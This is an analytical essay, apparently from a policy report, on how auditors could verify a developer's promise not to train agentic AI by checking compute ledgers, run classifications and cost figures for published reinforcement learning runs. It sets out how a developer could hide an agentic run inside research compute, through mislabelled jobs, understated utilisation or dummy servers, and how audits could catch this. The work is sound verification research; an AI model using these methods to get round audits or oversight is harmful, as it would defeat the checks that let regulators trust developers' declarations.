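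Outsiders could not have checked it in any case. OpenAI did not answer when asked when the two weeks had begun, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. Accounts of the scope also differ. Reuters reported without qualification that OpenAI was pausing training on Astra, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote only of "some frontier RL training" in a post quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

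### Size

Size is easier to check than purpose, since the ledger records it and the chip-hours have to add up. Lawmakers in California and New York have both relied on size. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York amended its RAISE Act to use almost the same definition. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), post-training can now push a model over the threshold even if its pretraining did not.

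These laws count the total compute across a chain of runs instead of the compute in a single run, so they cover a failed run that engineers resumed. If the run used 6 × 10²⁵ operations before the fault and the same number afterwards, neither part crosses the threshold alone, but the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ does.

Suppose a company has pretrained a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a researcher then gives it one day of experimental reinforcement learning. Including pretraining, the resulting checkpoint has used slightly more than 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so on a literal reading it is a frontier model too. The definitions that the law firms quote have no exception for research. In New York, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The definition doesn't mention release. The law takes effect on 1 January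 2027. Cooley reports that large developers will also have to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally.

Neither threshold depends on whether the reinforcement learning was agentic, however, and an agent built on a smaller model would fall below both.

Erben and colleagues use size differently, to decide how much detail a developer must record about one model. They would not require detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of the model's training compute. They based this figure on the error between two common methods of estimating training compute, one using the chips and hours and the other using the size of the model and its data. In a sample of 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Their geometric mean is within a factor of √1.4, or about 1.18, of either one,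 and Erben and colleagues rounded this 18 per cent up to 20.

An error of 20 per cent hardly matters when legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart. It matters much more to someone asking which methods a developer used, as one of Erben and colleagues' own examples makes clear. Ai2 gave its model Tülu 405B a post-training step in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The training itself takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text), and running a reference copy of the model takes another two. With 405 billion parameters and 150 million tokens, the compute is

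8 × 405 × 10⁹ × 150 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The step took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while training the original model took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 80,000 times as much. An exemption of 20 per cent of the original model's compute would be 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for a developer to repeat the step 16,000 times. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100 chips could do the arithmetic for one step in about twenty minutes.

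This step was no cause for alarm, since it raised the model's average benchmark score only from 58.2 to 61.2. But reinforcement learning has achieved far more within the same allowance. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used it to raise its R1-Zero model's score on the problems of a 2024 mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, or roughly 17 per cent of the two combined, so under the 20 per cent rule the developer might not have had to track it in detail.

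Erben and colleagues recognised that a technique using little compute could have a large effect, so they would let the regulator demand figures for any technique that seemed risky, however small. The regulator could use that power only if it knew, or at least suspected, that the technique had been used.

### Method

Whether a run breaks the tool-only promise depends on whether it involved agentic reinforcement learning. The size of the run, the reasons for it and what happened to the model afterwards don't matter. An auditor can look for evidence in the task environment, the code that calculates the reward and the saved rollouts. The reinforcement learning study breaks the promise, and so does the ablation if its coding tasks gave the model a terminal and not just a question.

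A drawback of the promise is that it forbids some useful work. Researchers who study how agents learn to cheat on their tasks, so that they can prevent it, will probably have to train some agents. The developer and the auditor could agree on an exemption, with a cap on compute or prior approval for each study, but the auditor would then again have to judge what the training is for.

A method test also has to establish where a run begins and ends. Generating rollouts can take much more compute than the weight updates that follow. A company could record the two as separate "data generation" and "fine-tuning" jobs, and neither entry would look like reinforcement learning.

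Erben and colleagues count a computation towards a model if it directly updates the final model's weights, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move, 540 times the 10¹¹ FLOP it used to learn from it. They count the play as part of the training because the games were valuable as training material for the version of the system that had played them, and would have been worth much less to a different system. By the same reasoning, a batch of agentic rollouts belongs with the update that uses it, even if a ledger lists the two separately.

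The prototype that became a teacher is a harder case. Suppose the company had trained it as an agent and saved transcripts of its successful attempts. The company could then train a released model to imitate those transcripts. This is ordinary training on examples, with no reward for outcomes, yet the released model might pick up much of the agent's behaviour. The company broke its promise when it trained the teacher, but the released model's declared recipe could still be accurate, and an auditor who checked only that recipe would miss the breach.

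### What becomes of the weights

Judging a run by its result avoids arguments about intentions. The ablation and the resumed run both ended up in products, so both were training runs. The researchers deleted the models their study produced, so the study was an experiment.

An auditor may not be able to tell what a company will eventually do with a run's checkpoint. The company can keep it for a year and then build a product from it. A promise to delete it is hard to verify because files are easy to copy. Technical methods of comparing and tracing weights can help, but they cannot establish how the company will use the weights in the future.

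Release is also a poor measure of use. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model that it had designed to work autonomously for very long periods and that had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use, noticed unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed, and paused access. By that measure, the model was still research. But it was already working as an agent, and a tool-only promise that overlooked it would be weak.

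Finally, a laboratory may keep a model's weights in-house but use the model to train others that it releases. Laboratories commonly do this through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI reports that Meta trained its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models this way, from a larger model called Behemoth. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute.

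According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the RAISE Act originally applied to a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The amended law no longer covers such models.

### How accounting standards treat discarded work

The most detailed rules for classifying runs by what becomes of them were written to count the compute behind a released model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, published one of the first sets in 2024. In *Measuring Training Compute*, the Forum recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches because, it argues, the final model does not explicitly include information from them.

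Two other recommendations in the Forum's brief could leave a run undeclared. One allows approximations that change the total by less than 5 per cent, though the brief's examples are minor operations inside a model, not whole stages of training. Under the other, a company that makes several variants of one model, each above a compute threshold, would report only the best variant in each six-month period. The company would not need to report an agentic variant that scored slightly worse than a conversational one.

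Erben and colleagues also recommend ignoring discarded branches, even though these can use a lot of compute. They compare the lessons from such a branch to the insights developers take from earlier work in the field, which nobody counts toward a new model's compute. They also want to spare companies the burden of tracking work that is a weak indicator of how capable the final model is.

The Commission reaches a similar result in the annex to its guidelines, but with important exceptions. When a developer assesses whether a model may pose systemic risk, it should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It may leave out work that helped "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research or a failed experiment in generating data. But if a model generates 100 private training samples and the developer uses the best 10, the compute for all 100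 counts. So does the compute used to train any earlier weights that the developer reuses, which brings in both the ablation and the resumed run. The compute used to train a teacher model does not count.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier proposed a rival set of accounting principles in 2025. They would count all compute upstream of the final system and require itemised reports. They note that the only public guidance they knew of came from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the industry's interests. Their main concern is that developers could game a standard. If it ignores the compute that goes into teacher models, for example, a developer near a threshold has a reason to put more of its compute into them.

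The choice of rule can greatly change the total in the invented ledger. Suppose the company's next model takes 700,000 GPU-hours to train and learns partly from the worked solutions. An older model used 300,000 GPU-hours to write those solutions, and the company never published them. Erben and colleagues would count 700,000, because they treat reusable synthetic data like any other dataset. The Commission would count 1 million. Casper, Bailey and Schreier would presumably also add the compute that trained the older model.

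The first two totals exclude the 400,000 GPU-hours of coding-reward ablations unless someone reused a checkpoint. The third may exclude them too, because it is unclear whether a branch counts as upstream if engineers learned from it but reused nothing. The two camps may therefore disagree more about teacher models and synthetic data than about discarded branches.

It seems right for a compute threshold to ignore branches that contributed nothing to the final model. Two companies that release equally capable models should not face different duties because one made more mistakes. The case for ignoring teacher models is weaker, given how much a student model can gain from one. Erben and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably estimate how much a teacher's compute improves the student. It is also hard to tell from a dataset which model wrote it, and a company that buys synthetic data should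 not look better than one that makes its own. These are good reasons to doubt any single total that includes teachers, but they don't justify a developer withholding which teachers it used.

### Itemised reports

An itemised report would avoid some of this dispute because regulators wouldn't have to accept a single total. Each could decide whether to include the line for teachers. Itemisation is even more useful for the tool-only promise, because a stage of agentic reinforcement learning would have its own line even if it used a thousandth of the compute. In a total, it would be too small to notice.

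Erben and colleagues argue that tracking rules make monitoring more complex and can burden the market, and that companies' internal estimates may be less formal than a regulator would need. They would let a developer certify that its unreported techniques together stay below 20 per cent, while keeping fuller records in case the regulator asks. This is sensible for a threshold, but an auditor of the tool-only promise would need the records themselves, since the certificate would be true whether or not one of the small techniques was agentic.

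Even a complete itemised report will omit the reinforcement learning study if the developer compiles it by working backwards from its released systems, because none of them came from that study. To find it, the auditor has to start from the chips and identify the method used in each job that ran on them.

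## Whether research compute could hold an undeclared agentic training run

Checking the method behind every job would be slow and intrusive. It is worth doing only if the compute that a ledger records as research could hold an agentic training run that a developer would want, and if no simpler check would expose that run. The argument that both conditions hold has four premises.

### The argument in four premises

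1. A developer's research compute far exceeds the cost of a useful agentic reinforcement learning run.
2. Auditors see research compute only as a total, or under labels that the developer wrote.
3. While it is running, an agentic run looks like legitimate research.
4. The developer can use the resulting model, or data from it, without anyone tracing it back to the run.

If all four are true of the same run, the developer can break its promise while its declared recipe stays accurate and its chip-hours still add up. This is not evidence that any developer has done so.

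Premise 1 is a factual claim that can be checked against published costs, though the answer may change as training methods and budgets change. Premise 2 depends almost entirely on how the parties design the audit. It is true if the auditor gets only a one-page summary, but false if the auditor can open any job's code and logs. Premises 3 and 4 depend on both facts and audit design. Agentic training shares chips and software with permitted work, and files are easy to copy, regardless of the audit agreement. But the agreement determines which measurements the auditor can take and whether the developer has to record each model's lineage. An auditor can challenge premise 2 by sampling ledger entries, premise 3 with hardware measurements, and premise 4 by tracing weights and data. If premise 1 is false, none of these checks is necessary.

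A longer run generally produces a better agent but is harder to pass off as an experiment. The argument therefore holds only if a run can be large enough to be useful and still small enough to look ordinary.

### What published runs cost

MiniMax reports in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that the full reinforcement learning run for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800 chips, which cost $534,700 to rent. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours at $2.07 each, near the middle of the price range that Denain and Wu assumed.

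The price leaves out an earlier and more expensive stage, in which MiniMax continued pretraining an existing model on 7.5 trillion tokens. M1 uses 45.9 billion of its parameters for each token, so at six operations per parameter this stage took

6 × 45.9 × 10⁹ × 7.5 × 10¹² ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Pretraining would have cost about $4.6 million at 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, almost nine times as much as the reinforcement learning. But a developer hiding an agent could declare all the pretraining, because the tool-only promise allows it to build a strong question-answering model, and conceal only the last and cheapest step.

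M1 is an imperfect example because most of its reinforcement learning was not agentic. MiniMax used nearly 50,000 mathematics problems, about 53,000 logic puzzles, 30,000 competitive programming problems and 25,000 general tasks. Only several thousand tasks involved repairing real software in a sandbox (an isolated environment where the model's code can run), with a reward for passing the tests. Agentic rollouts can take longer, since the chips may have to wait for outside programs, so $534,700 might buy less training if every task were agentic. But a developer could accurately describe a run like M1's as "reasoning training" even though part of it trained an agent, and that description could mislead auditors. In MiniMax's own tests, M1 scored 62 per cent on a set of airline customer-service tasks that require using tools, against 52 per cent for OpenAI's o3, although o3 did better on a similar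 set for retail.

DeepSeek's R1 cost less, at $294,000. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained a first model, R1-Zero, on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, then trained R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours. Creating training data took another 5,000 GPU-hours, bringing the total to 147,000 GPU-hours, priced at $2 each. This excludes pretraining and DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model. The figure is also for a reasoning model that was trained with very little reinforcement learning on software engineering.

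*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute, far below Epoch AI's earlier estimate of about a fifth. At 3.75 per cent, the run would fall well within the 20 per cent that Erben and colleagues would let a developer leave untracked.

Clearly agentic runs can be much cheaper, at least for smaller models. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on agentic coding using 256 H100 chips for about 16 hours. That is 4,096 GPU-hours, or roughly $8,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a research agent that cost about $1,700 to train, including 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on older A100 chips. An earlier agent, DR Tulu, cost more than $30,000. The saving came mainly from scoring each rollout in more detail,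 which cut the number of training steps from 1,900 to 140.

A developer that risked hiding an agent would presumably want one more capable than these. DeepSeek's V3.2 is a better guide to the cost. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that post-training, which included agentic coding, agentic search and general agentic tasks, cost more than 10 per cent as much as pretraining. Khatri and colleagues' percentage implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining for the model that R1-Zero started from. If V3.2's pretraining cost about the same, its post-training took at least 270,000 GPU-hours, or $530,000. That minimum covers several kinds of training, but it is close to the price of M1's run. DeepSeek says V3.2 performed comparably to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year.

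### A run of M1's size in MiniMax's research budget

Denain and Wu attributed 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million of research and development compute to final runs, which leaves about $109 million. M1's own run is among the final runs, since MiniMax released the model. A second run of the same size, recorded as research, would take

$534,700 ÷ $109 million ≈ 0.5 per cent

of the remainder. The result does not depend much on the uncertain cost of the Hailuo 02 video model. If that model cost as much as the top of Denain and Wu's range, final runs would take about 48 per cent of the total, and the hidden run would take 0.7 per cent of what was left.

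The $534,700 for M1 covers only one successful attempt, so a fairer calculation would add the cost of getting the run to work. Multiplying it by the ratio of total to final-run spending, about 4.4 at MiniMax and 10.4 at OpenAI, gives $2.4 million and $5.6 million, or 2 to 5 per cent of the $109 million. These ratios describe whole companies and may not suit a single project. The true figure could well be lower, because the developer could improve its methods openly on permitted question-answering tasks.

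The run would be more conspicuous while under way than its share of annual spending suggests. At $2 per GPU-hour, $109 million pays for about 6,200 chips running all year. A job on 512 of them would occupy 8 per cent of the research chips for three weeks and would be among the larger entries in that month's ledger. By the same method, OpenAI's research spending in 2024 would pay for roughly 260,000 chips, of which 512 is about 0.2 per cent. Premise 1 is therefore much more likely to hold for the largest developers.

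Checking total compute would not expose the run at either company, because the chip-hours add up to the same total however the company labels them. Comparing the research total with what a company of that size ought to spend would not expose it either, because nobody can predict that figure to within half a per cent. The range for Hailuo 02 alone is wide enough to contain 86 runs like M1's.

A FLOP threshold would be no better at catching such a run. At the 5 to 20 per cent utilisation that Denain and Wu give for reinforcement learning, 258,000 H800 GPU-hours is between 5 × 10²² and 2 × 10²³ FLOP, at most one-fiftieth of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Laws that add up compute across the whole chain of runs would also count the pretraining of the model the run started from. But in most cases that model would already be clearly above or below the threshold, and the extra reinforcement learning would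 not move it across.

### Runs that rival pretraining

Some developers have spent far more on reinforcement learning. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes a run "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. The run trained the model to reason and to use tools such as a code interpreter and a web browser.

Epoch AI estimates that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. If reinforcement learning was half of this, which is one reading of xAI's phrase, it cost about $245 million, more than twice MiniMax's entire research budget. OpenAI could have paid for it with about 5 per cent of its 2024 research spending. But the run would have filled all 200,000 chips for almost 26 days, and an auditor would probably not accept that it was an ablation.

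| Run | Main tasks in reinforcement learning | GPU-hours | Cost | Share of $109 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DEEPRUBRIC* | Online research | 750 | $1,700 | 0.002% |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, one run | Agentic coding | 4,096 | About $8,000 | 0.008% |
| R1, including R1-Zero | Single-turn reasoning | 147,000 | $294,000 | 0.27% |
| M1 | Mostly mathematics, logic and programming | 258,000 | $534,700 | 0.49% |
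| DeepSeek-V3.2, all post-training | Reasoning and agentic tasks | At least 270,000 | At least $530,000 | At least 0.49% |
| Grok 4, if half of training | Reasoning and tool use | About 123 million | About $245 million | 225% |

The table mixes different chips, and the costs cover slightly different things. These differences are much too small to explain the gap between Grok 4 and the other runs.

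The runs at the low end of the table may also become less relevant. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reasoning methods then made it worthwhile to use far more compute for post-training. The article cites an estimate that developers could increase this compute tenfold every four months, though Epoch AI did not expect that rate to last much more than a year. A study of very small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with model size, from about 20 per cent at 50 million parameters to about 28 per cent at 680 million. It would be risky to extend that trend to the models people use, since M1, for example, has 456 billion parameters.

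If the trend continues, a hidden agent that matched the best declared ones would need a run too large to pass as an experiment. But a developer might settle for a narrower agent and train a strong permitted model for one kind of work. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how continued pretraining and reinforcement learning brought an existing general-purpose model to frontier-level performance in agentic coding. Research budgets are growing too. Epoch AI put OpenAI's research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025.

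Premise 1 therefore holds for runs of M1's size at all three companies whose spending Denain and Wu examined. It fails at MiniMax and Z.ai for a run of Grok 4's size. A developer as large as OpenAI could afford such a run, but would struggle to satisfy premise 3.

### Research that is itself large-scale reinforcement learning

An auditor cannot treat every large reinforcement learning job in the research part of a ledger as suspicious, because researchers have good reasons to run them. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to study how reinforcement learning improves with compute, and published the results. They fitted each run to a curve:

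R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R(C) is the share of held-out problems the model solves after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the share it solved at the start, and A is the ceiling the method approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

The researchers needed long runs because a method that looked better on a small budget could turn out worse on a large one. They first tested individual changes for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and trained for longer when a change proved stable. They then combined the best choices into one recipe and ran ablations of it, removing one component at a time, at 16,000 GPU-hours each. They also trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, to check that its progress matched the curve fitted to the first half of the run.

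Each of the larger ablations by Khatri and colleagues used about four times as many GPU-hours as one of the agentic coding runs in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, and on newer chips. Their longest run used about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero. They trained their models to answer mathematics and coding problems without tools, so these runs would not have broken the tool-only promise. But a ledger entry listing only "RL ablation" and the number of GPU-hours could describe either their work or a useful agentic run.

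The curve also suggests that a hidden run could stop early and still be worthwhile. If B is 1, a model makes 80 per cent of its eventual gain by four times C_mid and 90 per cent by nine times C_mid, so more than half of the longer run's compute goes on moving from 80 to 90 per cent. A developer could skip that part, and the shorter job would look more like an experiment. However, the curve describes progress on problems similar to the training problems, and agentic tasks may behave differently.

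Other published research does train agents. The main experiment in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested 18 combinations of conditions at six settings each, with three repetitions, for a total of 324 runs. These took about 32,000 H100-hours, or roughly 100 per run. The whole project used about 61,000 H100-hours, including 1,000 for failed runs, pilots and calibration. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), each ablation used about as much compute as the main training run, which took about 288 GPU-hours for an agent with 8 billion parameters. An ablation of an agentic training method is normally a complete agentic training run with one thing changed, so a job correctly labelled as an ablation can still break the promise.

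Published accounts differ in how much they reveal about experimental and failed-run compute. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* lists its pilots and failures separately. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives GPU-hours only for the runs that led to its released checkpoints. Those runs used about 53,000 GPU-hours, of which the released reinforcement learning run used 763, or 1.4 per cent. The table explicitly excludes tests, discarded runs, retries, ablations and experimental branches. That is reasonable in a paper about one model, but the same table would give an auditor no information about the compute in which a run could be hidden.

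### Environments, people and the use of the result

Besides compute, an agentic training run needs tasks for the model to practise, software to simulate its environment, and graders to score the results. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on an agent for online research, describes agentic training data as "inherently scarce" and lists the cost of interacting with real environments among the difficulties. The agent's developers also found they needed a separate stage of training on agentic data before post-training, because general models lacked the right habits. If they are right, the hidden project would need more data and compute than the reinforcement learning run alone.

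Developers have found ways around much of the shortage. DeepSeek automatically generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for V3.2. *QUEST* (2026) provides an open recipe for training research agents entirely on synthetic tasks. MiniMax built its software engineering tasks from public code repositories and could use the projects' tests as graders. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) trained Z.ai's published base model further on up to 512 H200 chips. They released their training software and a large collection of environments.

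The need for environments therefore rules out fewer developers than it might seem to. It still helps an auditor, because the environments are evidence of agentic work. A job with thousands of sandboxes attached is hard to explain as question answering. The evidence is not conclusive, since a company may also test its models in such environments without training on them. The collection that Senghaas and colleagues released can be used for both training and testing.

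Keeping staff quiet may be a more serious obstacle. People have to build the environments, start the jobs, fix them when they fail and decide what to do with the result, and any of them might tell an auditor or a journalist. Author lists give a rough idea of how many people this takes. Khatri and colleagues' paper has nine authors, and the *INTELLECT-3* report has 22, who also built much of the software. Neither list necessarily includes everyone who operated the chips. A secret shared by ten or twenty people is hard to keep for years, especially when researchers often change employers.

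But an employee can report a violation only if they recognise it as one. Someone who maintains a coding environment may not know what the company promised about training agents, or may assume that research is exempt. Having many people involved is therefore a better safeguard if the developer tells its staff exactly what the promise covers and gives them a safe way to reach the auditor.

An agent has no value until someone uses it. A company that promised to build only tools could not openly sell an agent, which removes much of the commercial reason to train one. Using the agent internally would require more compute and let more people know about it, giving the auditor another chance to find it after training ends.

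The company could still benefit without running the agent for long. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for V3.2 in areas including agentic coding and search, then used them to generate training data for the final model. Models trained on this data performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. A tool-only developer could not openly do that further reinforcement learning, but the data alone would transfer most of the ability. DeepSeek did something similar with R1, using a checkpoint from an early stage of reinforcement learning to generate roughly 600,000 examples for later training. DeepSeek disclosed what it had done in both cases.

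These objections make deliberate concealment less attractive, especially for a small company with few staff to spare and no internal use for an agent. They do not affect premise 1, because none of the extra ingredients costs enough to change the comparison with a research budget of at least $109 million.

### Deliberate concealment and drift

Someone can deliberately conceal the training of an agent by recording the job as something else. An undeclared agent can also result from drift, in which an honest experiment grows beyond its recorded description, as with a two-day test that colleagues extended for a month.

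Ordinary research practice makes drift easy, even if nobody intends to hide anything. Khatri and colleagues went from tests of about 4,000 GPU-hours to a run of 100,000, a 25-fold increase, and the work was research throughout. In a company with products to improve, a run that had grown that much would also have produced a model someone might want to use. xAI says that while working on the previous model, it noticed the trends that led it to scale up reinforcement learning for Grok 4.

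An auditor should not take the word "experimental" as a sign that a model is weak or unfinished. DeepSeek describes V3.2-Speciale as an "experimental variant", developed to investigate the effect of letting the model think for longer, and reports that it surpassed GPT-5 and reached gold-medal standard in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek reported the model openly and trained it only on reasoning, so it is not a case of misclassification.

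Nobody has published figures on how often either kind of misclassification happens. Drift is probably more common, since nobody involved has to take a risk or keep a secret. Employees are also less likely to report it, because they may all know about the run and see nothing wrong with it.

Drift and deliberate concealment call for different evidence. After drift, the code, logs and messages are still accurate, and the team will probably explain what happened if the auditor asks. The auditor has to ask late enough, though, because a check in the first week would find an accurate label. If the concealment is deliberate, the people responsible have a reason to make the records match the label, so the auditor needs some evidence that those people do not control.

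A developer that hid an agent deliberately could still blame poor record-keeping. That excuse would be less convincing if the developer had agreed to update a job's stated purpose whenever the job exceeded its planned compute or someone reused its checkpoint. These updates would also catch many honest mistakes before anyone trained an agent for a month under the wrong label.

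## Listing every run and choosing which to check

The second premise of the concealment argument is that auditors see research compute only as a total or under labels the developer wrote. That is true of most published accounts, but developers know much more. Kyutai had logs of 3,534 separate runs for Moshi, and any company whose teams share chips needs some record of who is using which ones. An auditor who gets only a total therefore gets it because the two sides agreed to that.

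The main objection to listing every run is secrecy, since the list would show competitors which ideas a company's researchers think are worth pursuing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a technical answer. A second processor beside each AI chip, in a tamper-proof case, would combine detailed usage records into a broad claim, such as that a model's training used less than a stated number of FLOP, without revealing exact figures. But the tool-only promise has no FLOP limit, so such a claim would not help to check it. Petrie and colleagues think the same hardware could also verify which training techniques a developer used, although several technical problems remain. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors who can read the code need much less new technology, but will also see the developer's secrets.

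### Balancing the chip-hours

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) introduced compute accounting as a way for cloud companies to estimate how much compute a customer has used, though the term is a few years older. The total is useful even if nobody knows what the customer was doing, because it sets an upper limit on the size of any single job. In the invented ledger, however, research took 1.6 million GPU-hours, enough for six reinforcement learning runs the size of MiniMax's M1, so the limit does little to reassure an auditor.

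Scher and Thiergart describe a more demanding version, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) develops it in more detail. The auditor compares what the chips could have done with what the developer can show they did. This takes three steps.

The first step is to measure capacity by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they were available, which gives 2.4 million GPU-hours in the invented ledger. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's billing records give a count the developer doesn't control. If it owns them, someone has to visit to count them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes inspections in which officials compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the records. It also describes how people can defeat such a check. According to a 2026 US indictment,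 three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas that had copied labels and serial-number stickers. Inspectors should therefore test whether the equipment works. A developer that did the same would have to invent jobs for its dummy servers, and could conveniently list them as failed runs because nobody expects much output from those.

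The second step is to subtract the jobs that the auditor has verified. The chip-hours in the ledger are the developer's own figures, so one of the methods that Baker and colleagues suggest is to calculate how many each job should have needed:

chip-hours accounted for = operations in the job ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Suppose the spring model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, this needs about 700,000 GPU-hours, which matches the ledger. But if the auditor thinks a competent team would reach 50 per cent, the job accounts for only 560,000, and the developer has to explain the other 140,000. Those hours may be the result of honest inefficiency, but they are also almost as many as DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning and training data.

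Utilisation is much more uncertain for reinforcement learning, where Denain and Wu assumed between 5 and 20 per cent. A developer that reached 20 per cent but claimed 5 could finish the 400,000 GPU-hours of coding-reward ablations in 100,000 and use the other 300,000 for something else, which is more than the 258,000 that M1's reinforcement learning took. Scher and Thiergart also mention that chips often repeat some operations during training to save memory, so a job that needs 10²⁵ FLOP on paper may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. A developer could falsely claim to have repeated operations.

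A simpler check is to compare hardware-based and model-based estimates of the same training compute, which Erben and colleagues describe as one of several options for European regulators. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. Both kinds of estimate rely on information from the developer, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison would not expose a fraudulent report.

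In the third step, the auditor asks whether the remaining chip-hours are enough for a violation, which depends on how large a violation has to be. Suppose the auditor has accounted for everything in the invented ledger except the 100,000 GPU-hours of idle time and repairs. If the rule banned training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, such a run would need 6.9 million GPU-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, almost three times what all the chips could supply. The developer would pass, and the auditor could have stopped after the first step. But the tool-only promise has no minimum size, and 100,000 GPU-hours would be enough for 24 agentic coding runs like those in *Correctness vs Efficiency*.

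Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and warn that smaller violations may disappear in statistical noise. M1's reinforcement learning was well below that scale.

### What a perfect balance misses

Better measurements would reduce the unexplained remainder, but even reducing it to zero would not expose a misclassified run, because the run's chip-hours appear on both sides of the balance.

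Baker and colleagues divide verification into four claims: (1) the developer did the declared jobs as described, (2) those jobs follow the rules, (3) the known chips did nothing else, and (4) there are no hidden chips. They adapted this from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether declarations are correct and complete. Compute accounting tests only the third claim. A falsely labelled agentic run makes the first claim false. If a developer honestly describes an ablation of an agentic training method, the first claim is true but the second is false. An auditor could catch that ablation from its entry alone, provided the entry contains more than the word "ablation".

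### What a useful entry contains

Sorting runs into broad categories would not be enough, because one run can fit more than one category. Heim and colleagues sort AI jobs into design, training, enhancement and deployment. "Design" covers experiments with models, algorithms and datasets, and "enhancement" includes reinforcement learning, so the work of the two researchers who trained models on forty-step tasks to study instability fits both. Heim and colleagues also suggest using scale to exclude the vast majority of jobs. This makes sense for finding frontier training runs, but it would also exclude most experiments.

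A useful entry has to be specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. The example below is an invented entry for one of the coding-reward ablations.

| Field | Entry | What the auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Does partial credit speed up learning? | Research notes and interviews |
| Starting checkpoint | Spring model after pretraining | The saved checkpoint |
| Code version | Fingerprint of the exact code | The saved code and a partial re-run |
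| Data or environments | 12,000 written coding questions, no tools | Saved rollouts |
| Reward source | Program that compares each answer with a reference | Reward code and saved scores |
| Chip-hours | 50,000 planned, 48,000 used | Billing or scheduling records |
| Outputs | Six checkpoints, 2 million rollouts, one internal report | The stored files |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The environments and the reward source matter most for the tool-only promise. If the model had a terminal, the saved rollouts would show that the description "written coding questions, no tools" was false, whereas "RL on coding tasks" would still be true.

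The other fields help with drift. If the team had its answer about partial credit in the second week but the job ran for another month, the auditor can ask why. The registry that Scher and Thiergart describe would not lead the auditor to ask this, because it contains the checkpoints, data, settings and random seed needed to repeat a training run, but not the reason for doing it. The reason is also the hardest field to verify. Baker and colleagues suggest interviewing employees and asking them to check the declarations about their own work, which would at least make it harder for one manager to invent a purpose for a whole team's runs.

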